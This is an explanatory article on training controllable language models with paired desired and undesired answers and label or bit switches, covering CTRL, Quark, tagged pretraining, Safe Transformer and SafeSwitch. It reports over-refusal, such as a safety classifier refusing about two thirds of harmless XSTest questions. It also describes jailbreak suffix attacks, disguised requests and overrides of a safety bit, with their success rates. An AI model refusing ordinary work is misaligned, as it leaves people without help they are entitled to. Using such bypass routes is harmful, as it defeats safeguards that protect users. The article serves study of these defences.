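# Training Controllable Language Models on Pairs of Desired and Undesired Behaviour

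## What contrastive pairs and control variables are

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning usually targets one behaviour, such as answering politely or refusing dangerous requests. It can also target two opposed behaviours at once if every example is labelled with the behaviour it shows. If the training works, whoever runs the model can then choose the behaviour by setting the label.

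Suppose someone sends a model a poem and asks whether it is good enough for a magazine. One answer begins "Not yet" and goes through the weak lines, while another begins "Absolutely" and praises them all. These answers form a contrastive pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, or to prompts of the same kind, that show opposite behaviours. The developer labels the candid answer s = 1 and the flattering answer s = 0, adds both to the training data, and does the same for many other prompts.

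The control variable, s, may be a word in the prompt, a system prompt (an operator's standing instruction, placed before the conversation), a number fed into the network, or a multiplier on some of the weights. A mode is the model's behaviour at one value of s. The default behaviour is what the model does when nobody sets s. It needs separate attention because a model whose training examples were all labelled has not been trained to work without a label. Leakage occurs when behaviour trained for one mode appears in another mode or in the default.

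### Keeping one behaviour or keeping both

The plainest form of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, a model π has the loss

loss = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the sum of its surprise at each token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and a token to which it gave one half costs 0.693 nats. A control variable changes only what stands to the right of the bar, where s joins x. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) uses exactly this loss, with three labelled answers to each prompt.

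Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from comparisons: two answers to one prompt, of which somebody preferred y⁺ and rejected y⁻. Developers used to train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both stages with a single loss. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, is short. If answers earn a reward r and the model must stay near a reference model π₀, the best answer distribution is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), where a larger β holds the model closer to π₀. Solving for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. The usual model of preference makes the chance that y⁺ beats y⁻ equal to σ(r⁺ − r⁻), with σ the logistic function, and in that difference the normalising constant cancels. What remains is

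loss = −ln σ( β·ln[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·ln[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Training therefore raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Ordinary SFT and DPO each leave the model with one behaviour. SFT on the candid answers produces a candid model, and DPO with candour preferred suppresses flattery. Conditional training keeps both behaviours and labels them with s. With SFT, the developer adds s to the input and trains on both answers. With DPO, the developer adds s and swaps y⁺ and y⁻ whenever s changes, so that the flattering answer is preferred at s = 0. The answer pairs may be identical to those in ordinary preference training, but the answer rejected there is now correct for one value of s.

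None of this requires changing every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix W fixed and learn a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Compared with full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. It also provides a control variable with almost no extra work, because users can raise or lower the multiplier α in W + αBA, or make it negative.

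Other control variables act on the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for every token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of the architecture on the residual stream. Because layers communicate by adding to this vector, a developer can also add a direction that represents a concept, or a coordinate that holds the value of s.

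### Why training teaches the model to use the label

The model learns to use s only because s helps it predict the answers, since the SFT loss has no term for control. One can calculate how much s helps.

Take a prompt x and let s be a fair coin, independent of x. Write p₁ for the distribution of candid answers to x and p₀ for the distribution of flattering ones. A predictor that ignores s faces candid answers half the time and flattering answers the other half, so what it sees is the mixture m = ½p₁ + ½p₀. For any predictor q that ignores s, the average loss equals H(m) + KL(m‖q). Here H is entropy, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q = m. The best such predictor is therefore the mixture itself, with loss H(m). A predictor that uses s can reach ½H(p₁) + ½H(p₀). The difference,

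H(m) − ½H(p₁) − ½H(p₀)

is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions.

This is the whole incentive to use s. Knowing s can lower the loss by at most the information in s, which for a fair coin is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per answer, however long the answer is. Training reaches this limit when the two modes never give the same answer. If their answers overlap, the incentive is smaller. For example, if only two answers are possible, and the candid mode gives "Not yet" 90% of the time while the flattering mode gives it 10% of the time, the incentive is 0.37 nats.

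The extra loss falls on the tokens where the answers diverge. Once a predictor without s has processed "Not", it assigns nearly all its probability to the candid answers and then predicts as well as a predictor that was given s. For our two answers, the full 0.693 nats therefore fall on the first token, which is where researchers working on switchable safety modes look for separation between the modes. If both answers had opened with "Thank you for sharing this", those words would add no extra loss, and the loss would fall on the first word after them. Averaged over 200 tokens, the maximum incentive to use s is about 0.0035 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the average loss could easily miss whether the model has learned to use the label.

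The first few words of an answer reveal its mode, so training does little to make the model keep using s after that point. If someone forces a flattering opening onto an answer while s = 1, the model faces a combination that never appeared in the training data, and it may well continue in the flattering style despite s.

The coin was independent of the prompt, but in real data s often depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt alone allows a correct guess of s with probability q, and the two sets of answers do not overlap. The predictor that ignores s then loses only −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the remaining uncertainty about s.

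| Probability of guessing s from the prompt | Loss saved by using s (nats per answer) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 75% | 0.562 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 95% | 0.199 |
| 99% | 0.056 |
| 100% | 0 |

Average guessing accuracy can make a dataset look better than it is. The incentive is 0.199 nats when s can be guessed from every prompt with 95% accuracy. If nine prompts in ten determine s completely and the tenth gives no information about it, average accuracy is also 95%, but the incentive is only 0.069 nats, all from the tenth prompt.

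At 100%, the loss is the same whether the model uses s or the prompt. If every question about poetry in the training set came with a candid answer and every question about business plans with a flattering one, "follow the label" and "follow the topic" would fit the data equally well. The model might still learn to follow the label, since a fixed token is an easy cue, but it could fit the data without doing so. When somebody later sets s = 0 for a poem, the outcome depends on which rule the model learned.

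DPO gives the same figures. If s is a fair coin flip, each answer wins half the time, so a model that ignores s minimises its loss by favouring neither, which gives −ln σ(0) = ln 2. If the prompt predicts s with probability q, the lowest loss without s is the figure in the table for that q, while a model that uses s can bring its loss close to zero.

The prompts in the training data must therefore not predict s. Pairing guarantees this because every prompt occurs once with each label. A developer could instead choose each prompt's label by coin flip and write one answer to match, which makes prompt and label independent on average and covers twice as many prompts with the same number of answers. But if the dataset is small, the model can memorise each prompt's label over repeated passes, and the prompt then predicts s perfectly on the training set. How much this matters in practice has to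 be tested, and researchers who trained a switch for step-by-step reasoning have compared paired and unpaired data directly.

For running text, which has no prompts to pair, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express a model's incentive to use a label as I(Y;F|C), the information that the label F carries about the upcoming text Y beyond what the context C provides. Their example is a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the context, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit, and whoever writes the context controls the inference. A model that receives the source as an input does not need to infer it. To strengthen this incentive, Castillo and colleagues spliced segments of their training documents so that the preceding text predicted the next segment less well, which is roughly the effect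 that pairing has for prompts.

Independence makes the model use s, but the model must also learn where s should make no difference. A question about the capital of France should get the same answer in the candid and flattering modes. *MOSAIC* (2026) addresses this problem for safety tokens, which are learned on top of a frozen model and each switch on refusals for one category of request. A model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse harmless requests just because a token is present. *MOSAIC* therefore runs the frozen model on harmless requests without any tokens and trains the version with tokens to match the resulting output probabilities.

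### Control codes, reward tokens and tagged pretraining

Language models were conditioned on labels before they were trained on contrastive pairs. Castillo and colleagues trace the conditioning of generated text on explicit attributes to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), from Salesforce Research, applied the method to a large general model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 GB of text with a control code at the start of every sequence. The codes were based on the source of the text (Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, a particular subreddit), so nobody had to label anything by hand. The loss was the ordinary one with the code c added to the condition, so the model learned p(x|c) instead of p(x). Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when the code was for horror, and a satisfied customer's review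 with a rating of 4.0 when the code was for reviews.

CTRL's data contained no contrastive pairs, and the source of a passage is often clear from its text. Keskar and colleagues used this to identify a passage's likely source, by finding which source's code made the passage most likely. By the argument above, the more accurately the opening words identify the source, the less the code helps the model predict the rest of the passage. The code was still sure to matter for the first word, which has no other context before it.

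A code for the source of a text selects a style. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, instead labelled text by how good it was, and their labels ran from worst to best. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Sample continuations from the model and score each with a reward function, for instance a classifier of toxic language.
2. Sort everything sampled so far by score, cut it into equal groups (five in the toxicity experiment) and give each group its own reward token.
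3. Train the model to produce each continuation after its token, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The model always generates both new samples and the final output with the best token in place. Lu and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 large and tested it on prompts known to draw out offensive text, with 25 continuations for each prompt. The probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035, while perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a larger model, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 0.044 with a perplexity of 14.3.

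Training on the best group alone lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Keeping the bad text in training under its own labels avoided this loss of quality, which Lu and colleagues suspect came from overfitting to the best samples. The tokens also gave graded control, since toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best at every stage of training. But toxicity also fell under every token, including the worst, as training went on. A Quark token marks a rank within the current pool, not a fixed level of toxicity, and the pool becomes less toxic as samples drawn with the best token are added. This suits removing toxicity better than switching between two known behaviours, because the meaning of the bad setting keeps changing.

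Lu and colleagues also proposed erasing the embeddings of the bad tokens (the vectors through which the model reads them) before a public release, so that nobody could select those groups. They presented this as a way to make undesired behaviour less likely and did not claim that it removes the behaviour from the weights.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the labels from the start of a model's training. They put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence or line of the pretraining text, depending on whether a classifier's score passed a threshold, and then generated text after the "good" tag. Tagging each segment worked much better than tagging whole documents. In a model of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.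 Filtering out the bad text improved behaviour nearly as much, but on two of three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Korbak and colleagues had argued that undesired text should stay in the data, where the model can learn from it without imitating it.

They also compared using tags throughout training with adding them late. The model trained with tags from the start scored 0.0013 on leaks of personal information, and one trained with them only in the second half scored 0.0018. The gap was wider under attack. An automated adversary needed ten rounds to raise the first model's leak score to the level that a model only fine-tuned with tags reached after one round, and it was still making progress after the tenth. The models are very small by current standards, and the classifiers that assigned the tags also graded the results, so the scores don't reflect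 anything a classifier fails to detect.

The tags in this work are ordinary tokens, so the model learns to predict them as well as to condition its output on them. It can therefore generate a "bad" tag in the middle of a text and continue with undesired text. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak prevented this by setting the probability of both tags to zero when sampling for the toxicity and personal-information tasks, so that the "good" tag at the beginning was the only one in the text.

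In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied tagging to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using a single tag for potentially unsafe content. They inserted the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of each unsafe passage, and never in safe text. They used it mainly to detect unsafe text rather than to control the model's behaviour directly. As the model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the tag is to be the next token after each candidate continuation, and discards the half of the candidates where it is most likely.

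After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% against a model that had them only in fine-tuning. I would not attribute the whole gap to when the tags were introduced. The first model also seems to have been pretrained on Maini and colleagues' rewritten web text, refusals and moral lessons, which alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

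Work in 2026 made the labels more detailed. *Introspective X Training* (2026) puts either a five-step quality label or a written critique before each document, so the label can include the reasons for the rating. Castillo and colleagues moved furthest from one-bit labels. For their model of about three billion parameters, they labelled each segment with a selection from 844 units of meaning, derived from the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns, without labels, to split another model's activations into many parts). A separate encoder processes these labels, and information passes only from the encoder to the text stream.

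They then let an adversary append text to the user's request to undo the steering. Their model kept 92% of its score for expressing the chosen concept, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary instruction in the prompt, kept 26%. A Pythia model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same steered conversations and given the instruction in its prompt, kept 85%, though it had responded more strongly to steering than their model before any attack. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, undid the steering for 21 of the 47 concepts that the fine-tuned model had expressed, against 2 of 37 for their model, which had labels in its pretraining data.

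In that comparison, the base model, the architecture and the timing of the labels all differ. Castillo and colleagues ran a more controlled one at 400 million parameters, against an ordinary model trained with the same data and recipe. Their model again held up better, scoring 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 after the attacks, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. The protection covers only the text input. Attacks that directly changed the network's internal activations weakened this steering about as much as they weakened methods added after training.

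## A safety bit built into the network

Castillo and colleagues protected their labels from text attacks by giving them a separate encoder. Safe Transformer, which Feng and colleagues published in March 2026, also keeps the label out of the text, but reduces it to one bit, s, in the middle of the network. The model answers as usual when s = 1 and refuses when s = 0. By default, a classifier inside the network sets the bit from the prompt, but an operator can read the bit before the answer begins and overwrite it.

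Feng and colleagues added the bit to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about one billion parameters, which already refuses some dangerous requests. Ordinary safety training spreads refusal across the weights, which makes it hard to see why a model refused a request or to correct a mistaken refusal. A bit whose location and meaning are known should make both easier.

### The Free Transformer

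Most of the architecture comes from Fleuret's *The Free Transformer* (2025). His starting example is a model that writes positive and negative film reviews. An ordinary transformer generates one word at a time, each making one kind of review more likely, without first choosing which kind to write.

Fleuret reduces this to a coin flip Z followed by a string of symbols, each of which copies Z except for an error with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Z is 1. A predictor given Z assigns the next symbol a 0.9 chance of being 1, while a predictor given only a first symbol of 1 assigns it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second symbol is an erroneous 0, the second predictor's estimate drops to one half, and it has to start inferring Z again.

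The Free Transformer feeds random bits into its middle layer, so that the model can make such choices once and then stick to them. When it writes, these bits come from a random number generator. That would not work in training, because random bits would have nothing to do with the text to be predicted. An encoder therefore reads the whole training text and produces bits that fit it. The encoder could also cheat by copying the text into the bits, so the loss puts a price on information:

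loss = cross-entropy + (1/T) Σₜ max(0, KLₜ − κ)

Here T is the number of tokens, and KLₜ measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes at position t departs from a uniform one. Divergence up to the allowance κ incurs no penalty. Each position has 16 bits, or 65,536 possible codes.

A toy experiment shows what the bits come to represent. Fleuret trained a small model on strings of 64 underscores, each with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and exclamation marks scattered over a sixteenth of the characters. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per token, the model ignored the codes. At 1/8 of a bit they held the position of the block, at one bit they also held the exclamation marks, and at eight bits they held the entire string and generation broke down. Over the whole string, 1/64 of a bit per token comes to one bit, which is too little to specify which of 57 possible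 positions the block is in. That takes about 5.8 bits, so the eight bits available at 1/8 per token are enough. The exclamation marks take about 22 more, which fit within the 64 bits available at one bit per token.

Fleuret also trained models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, using 3 to 4% extra computation. After one trillion tokens, with an allowance of half a bit per token, the larger model scored 62.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), compared with 59.2% for an ordinary model. It solved 29.9% of the HumanEval+ programming problems, while the ordinary model solved 26.8%. Most other scores changed little.

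Nobody chooses what these bits mean, because their content depends on the data and the allowance. Feng and colleagues kept these unlabelled bits, which they call u, and added one bit whose meaning they set through training.

### From the prompt to the answer

A prompt passes through Safe Transformer as follows.

1. The lower layers of the Llama model turn the prompt into a vector hₜ at each position t.
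2. An encoder reads all these vectors. It is bidirectional, meaning that each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, which an ordinary language model does not allow.
3. A small "write-in" network turns the encoder's output into logits, numbers whose sign decides whether a bit is 1 or 0. One of them, zₜ, is the safety logit.
4. The sign of the safety logit at the last position T gives the bit: s = 1 if z_T > 0, and s = 0 otherwise. In a variant, the average of zₜ over all positions takes the place of z_T.
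5. The model copies s to every position and joins it to a random code uₜ, which gives cₜ = [s; uₜ].
6. A "read-out" network turns each cₜ into a vector rₜ.
7. In a cross-attention block, the vectors h supply the queries and the vectors r supply the keys and values: h′ = Attention(Q = h, K = V = r).
8. The upper layers process h′ and output the probabilities of the next token.

Step 1 and steps 5 to 8 repeat for each new token, with s fixed and the random codes drawn in advance. To set the bit by hand, the operator skips steps 2 to 4 and writes 0 or 1 into step 5.

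Copying s to every position makes it a strong signal, because attention computes a weighted average of the value vectors. If the read-out network were linear, each rₜ would be the sum of a part that depends on s and a part that depends on uₜ. Averaging would leave the s part unchanged, since it is the same at every position, while the random uₜ parts would partly cancel. Flipping s would then add a fixed vector to the activations, much as steering does. Chat models are known to have a direction in the residual stream that largely governs refusal, so training may only have had to connect s to that direction.

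Feng and colleagues call the module an information bottleneck because everything in r has to pass through a few bits. In the Free Transformer, the keys and values were the sum of the ordinary activations and the code, but here they come from the code alone. The prompt does not seem to pass through the bottleneck, however. During generation, u is random and s is one bit, so together they can carry almost no information about the prompt to the upper layers. Since the model still answers the question it received, the prompt's content must travel with h, presumably along the residual connection that normally runs around an attention block.

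An experiment with u supports this reading. Feng and colleagues fixed s = 1, drew ten different sets of random codes and always took the most probable token. A request for three tips on staying healthy produced nine different answers in ten runs, and a request to describe photosynthesis produced six. The answer for the capital of France was the same all ten times. They describe u in their abstract as carrying semantic content, but in this test it changed the wording and style, not the facts.

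### A classifier first, then a switch

Training had two stages. In the first, Feng and colleagues left the Llama model unchanged and trained only the encoder and the write-in network, on 36,000 prompts without answers. Half were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, labelled safe. The other half, labelled unsafe, came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with answers rated for harm. The loss was the sum of a supervised term for the safety bit and a KL term that kept the remaining bits close to uniform.

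The classifier separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on examples held back from training. The average safety logit was 17.0 for safe prompts and −14.3 for unsafe ones. As probabilities, both averages imply less than a one-in-a-million chance of error.

In the second stage they kept the encoder fixed and trained the read-out network and rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention weights of the upper layers. They trained on 9,000 Alpaca prompts, each in a contrastive pair. For example, the question "What are the benefits of using a data visualization tool?" came with a helpful explanation when s = 1 and with "This is something I cannot assist with." when s = 0. They drew every refusal at random from a list of twelve such sentences.

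The prompts contain no information about s and the two kinds of answer hardly ever coincide, so using the bit lowers the model's loss by nearly the maximum of 0.693 nats per answer. The refusing mode is also very easy to learn, because its answers do not depend on the prompt. A model reaches the lowest possible loss in this mode, ln 12 or about 2.5 nats per answer, by giving each of the twelve sentences a probability of one twelfth.

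None of the prompts in the second stage was dangerous. The model learned to refuse questions about data visualisation when s = 0, but it received no training on dangerous requests at s = 1, so its response to them depends only on the behaviour of the original Llama model.

### Results with the bit set by hand and by the classifier

Feng and colleagues tested the bit on *XSTest*, a set of questions that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand to detect models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) or how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. Another 200 questions are dangerous and differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as changing "a Python process" to "a person". The unsafe questions are included because a model that answers everything would get full marks on the safe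 ones.

| Setting | Safe questions answered | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model, no bit | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| s = 1, set by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| s = 0, set by hand | 0% | 100% |
| s set by the classifier | about 32% | 99.5% |
| Correct s for every question (calculated) | 95.2% | 100% |

With the switch set to s = 0, the model refused all 450 questions, including dangerous ones of a kind that the second stage never covered. With s = 1, its results were nearly the same as the original model's, so this test showed no sign of refusals carrying over into the answering mode.

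With s = 1, the model still refused 39.0% of the unsafe questions, compared with 42.0% for the original model, a difference of six questions out of 200. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the override could let someone bypass the safety mechanism, but note that this requires access to the model's internals. The added risk looks small in this case, since a person with that access could run the original Llama model and get about as many unsafe answers.

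When the classifier set the safety bit, the model refused about two thirds of the safe questions. The model answers a safe question only if the classifier sets s = 1, and at s = 1 it leaves at most 4.8% of safe questions unanswered. The classifier must therefore have set s = 1 for between 32% and 37% of the safe questions. If it had set the bit correctly every time, the scores would have been 95.2% and 100%, as in the bottom row of the table.

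Across all 450 questions, the original model responded appropriately to about 321 and the model with the classifier to about 279. The classifier caught nearly every unsafe question, but it also labelled so many safe questions unsafe that the total fell. XSTest is deliberately hard, and the rate of false refusals on everyday requests would surely be much lower, but refusing two thirds of the safe questions is still a lot. Röttger and colleagues reported in 2023 that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the same safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, which they treated as a striking case of exaggerated safety. GPT-4 at that time fully refused 6.4%.

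### Why the classifier fails on harmless questions

Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, or excessive sensitivity to particular words. Feng and colleagues similarly describe a classifier that reacts to "kill" regardless of context. Neither account explains why a classifier with almost perfect test scores would do this, but its training data are a likely cause.

All the safe prompts came from one dataset and all the unsafe prompts from another, so the classifier could predict the label from differences in length, tone or typical phrasing instead of from harmfulness. Pairing prevented this in the second stage, but the first stage had no pairs. The held-out prompts came from the same two datasets, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. Feng and colleagues chose the unsafe prompts because at least one answer to each had been unsafe, so some of the prompts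 themselves may have been fairly innocent, which would push the classifier further towards refusal.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had already studied classifiers of this type in *False Sense of Security*. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with Alpaca or a similar dataset as the safe class and a collection of harmful prompts as the unsafe class. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful prompts that the classifier had not seen. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the original datasets, so high accuracy there evidently doesn't require any understanding of harm.

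Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the test prompts with harmless ones without changing the sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The Llama classifier classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless, but 96.0% after they were also paraphrased. Their classifiers wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the safe questions from XSTest, and Safe Transformer's classifier wrongly flagged 63 to 68%.

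Safe Transformer may have the same fault, though this isn't proof. Its encoder is larger than these classifiers, was trained on far more prompts, and misses fewer dangerous requests on unfamiliar data. But its XSTest results closely match theirs, and the way its training set was built gives reason to expect the fault.

When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time on four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models have the relevant knowledge, but the classifiers fail to extract it. This suggests a fairly easy repair for Safe Transformer. Its switch was trained separately and accepts a bit from any source, so a developer could replace only the classifier. However, the models Wang and colleagues asked had at least four billion parameters, and a model with one billion might judge prompts less well.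 Wang and colleagues also did not ask their models this question about the prompts in XSTest.

### Attack success

Feng and colleagues also measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Their questions came from three sets: AdversarialQA (500 elaborate requests), DangerousQA (200 short, direct ones) and CatQA (550 across several categories of harm). They asked each question directly and then in three disguised forms, which added a request for step-by-step reasoning, wrapped the question in a dialogue, or appended a suffix designed to break the safety training. The comparison model, labelled SFT below, is the same Llama model fine-tuned only on the 9,000 helpful answers.

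| Share of attacks that succeeded (%) | Original model | SFT | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, direct | 33.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| AdversarialQA, step-by-step | 35.6 | 21.4 | 2.4 |
| AdversarialQA, dialogue | 10.8 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| AdversarialQA, suffix | 29.6 | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| DangerousQA, average | 17.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| CatQA, average | 28.1 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Average of the three sets | 24.1 | 16.6 | 2.2 |

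Feng and colleagues describe the attack success rate in their abstract as near-zero, which is true for DangerousQA and CatQA, where no test exceeded 0.7%, but not for the suffix attack on AdversarialQA. That attack succeeded on one request in five, and the SFT model resisted it much better. Averaging the safety logit over all positions, instead of reading it at the last one, lowered the rate only to 18.6%.

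Feng and colleagues think the suffix shifts the safety logit, and that AdversarialQA differs from the classifier's training data. The results fit this explanation. If the model at s = 1 is as easy to attack as the original, the classifier stopped more than nine in ten of the direct requests that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about three in ten of those with a suffix. Someone who can only type a prompt can still change the classifier's input, even without access to the bit.

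They also say the bottleneck prevents attacks that work through reasoning. The tests don't support this, because the classifier is a simpler explanation for the same results. If it recognises the request as dangerous and sets s = 0, the model recites one of its twelve sentences, whatever reasoning the prompt asked for. Showing that the bottleneck itself protects the model would require running the attacks with s = 1 set by hand and comparing the results with those of the original model.

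All three sets contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would score zero on each. The low success rates should therefore be considered alongside the 68% of safe XSTest questions that went unanswered. A difference in training data also weakens the SFT comparison, which Feng and colleagues included to isolate the effect of Safe Transformer's architecture. The SFT model was trained on neither the refusals nor the 18,000 prompts labelled unsafe.

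Feng and colleagues report no test of how reliably the bit controls an answer once it is under way. This matters because nearly all of the training signal for s falls on the first few tokens, as the previous section explained. Safe Transformer does supply s at every position, which may help. A direct check would be to set s = 0, write the opening of a helpful answer for the model and see whether it continues.

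### The cost in ability

The module made the model worse at other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, accuracy fell by a third, from 36.1% to 24.0%. It also fell on MMLU from 46.2% to 41.7%, on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage) from 44.8% to 40.3%, and on ARC-Easy (simple science questions) from 72.0% to 70.7%.

Feng and colleagues offer two reasons for the drop in arithmetic. The training data contained no mathematics, and the bottleneck may discard information that reasoning needs. Their comparison model, trained on the same helpful answers but without the bottleneck, scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so narrow data can account for about 2.5 of the 12.1 points lost. The other 9.6 must come from the module or from the refusals in the second stage. On MMLU the comparison model lost just 0.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the safety-bit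 model. Feng and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but it may help less than they hope.

The random codes are another possible cause. They can change the wording of an answer, which is harmless in a poem, but a slightly different step in a calculation could lead to a wrong result. Feng and colleagues describe the setting for these tests both as s = 1 and as automatic, so some of the lost points may also be mistaken refusals.

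Fleuret's models also had random codes, and most of their scores held steady or improved. They were trained with the codes from the start, and their attention block could still draw keys and values from the ordinary activations. Either difference might explain why a similar module did damage when Feng and colleagues added it to a finished model. A safety bit does not need such a module. For example, a later section describes flags stored in reserved dimensions of a model's activations.

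### Would a canned refusal do as well?

A much simpler system would run the same lower layers and the same classifier. If the safety logit were negative, it would stop and print one of the twelve refusal sentences. Otherwise, it would pass the prompt to the original Llama model. This system would need no second stage of training, and its operator could read and overwrite the bit just as easily.

Based on the figures above, it would answer roughly 27% to 37% of the safe questions in XSTest, compared with 32% for Safe Transformer, and refuse nearly all of the unsafe ones. On prompts that passed the classifier, it would perform as well as the original model, which scores 36.1% on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues did not test such a system, even in the appendix, where the SFT model is the only trained baseline. On the evidence they give, the canned refusal would be about as safe as Safe Transformer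 and clearly more capable.

A trained refusal can still be worth having if it does more than recite a sentence. SafeSwitch, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) presented in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, keeps the classifier outside the network and trains the refusals to include an explanation. Two small networks read the model's hidden states. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. Their product is the probability of a harmful answer:

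p(unsafe) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If this exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch makes refusals more likely by adding a trained correction, T_R, to the weights, T, of the final layer, which converts the last hidden state into token probabilities. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. Han and colleagues estimate compliance after the model has written three tokens, because those tokens reveal a good deal about whether it will comply. The two estimates together then predicted harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B with an F1 score of over 90%. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

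Han and colleagues compared the original model, the model with the correction always applied, and the model with the correction applied only when the classifier triggers it. Safe Transformer does not include this comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure (%) | Original model | Correction always on | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 58.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
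| Score on harmless requests that look harmful | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| General instructions (Alpaca-eval) | 32.6 | 17.2 | 30.6 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 68.1 | 66.9 | 68.1 |

SafeSwitch kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the damage. It still lost 11 points on harmless requests that look harmful, and 23.5 points with Ministral-8B, one of the three other models. For the Llama model, the share of refusals that came with a reason and a constructive suggestion rose from 33% to 70%, which a fixed sentence could not have achieved.

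The headline safety figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the training refusals answered requests from SORRY-Bench itself and from TrustLLM, the other safety test. When Han and colleagues trained the correction on TrustLLM alone, the model fulfilled 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, which is half the original rate but more than four times the headline figure.

Other designs put the classifier inside the model without a bottleneck. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that safety training is fragile because it relies on models learning to judge harm implicitly. They add a special token whose output explicitly classifies the request and then guides attention and decoding. On their project page, they report a headline reduction in successful jailbreaks from 93% to 1%, with less than 20% additional computation.

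Refusal is an odd choice for demonstrating a trained switch, since it is one of the few behaviours that a fixed sentence can replace. Feng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using the same method to switch between C and Python code, English and Chinese, formal and casual style, or male and female characters in role play. Canned text could not replace any of these, so a trained switch would be more useful for them. A fair test would need to compare the bit with a plain instruction in the system prompt, which already handles most of these choices. The twelve refusals also provide little evidence of how well the second stage would work when both modes have to produce long answers that depend on the prompt.

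All results for Safe Transformer come from a single model with one billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues say they do not know how the method scales. No independent replication or version for a larger model appears to have been published by early October 2026.

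## Secret strings that select one of three safety modes

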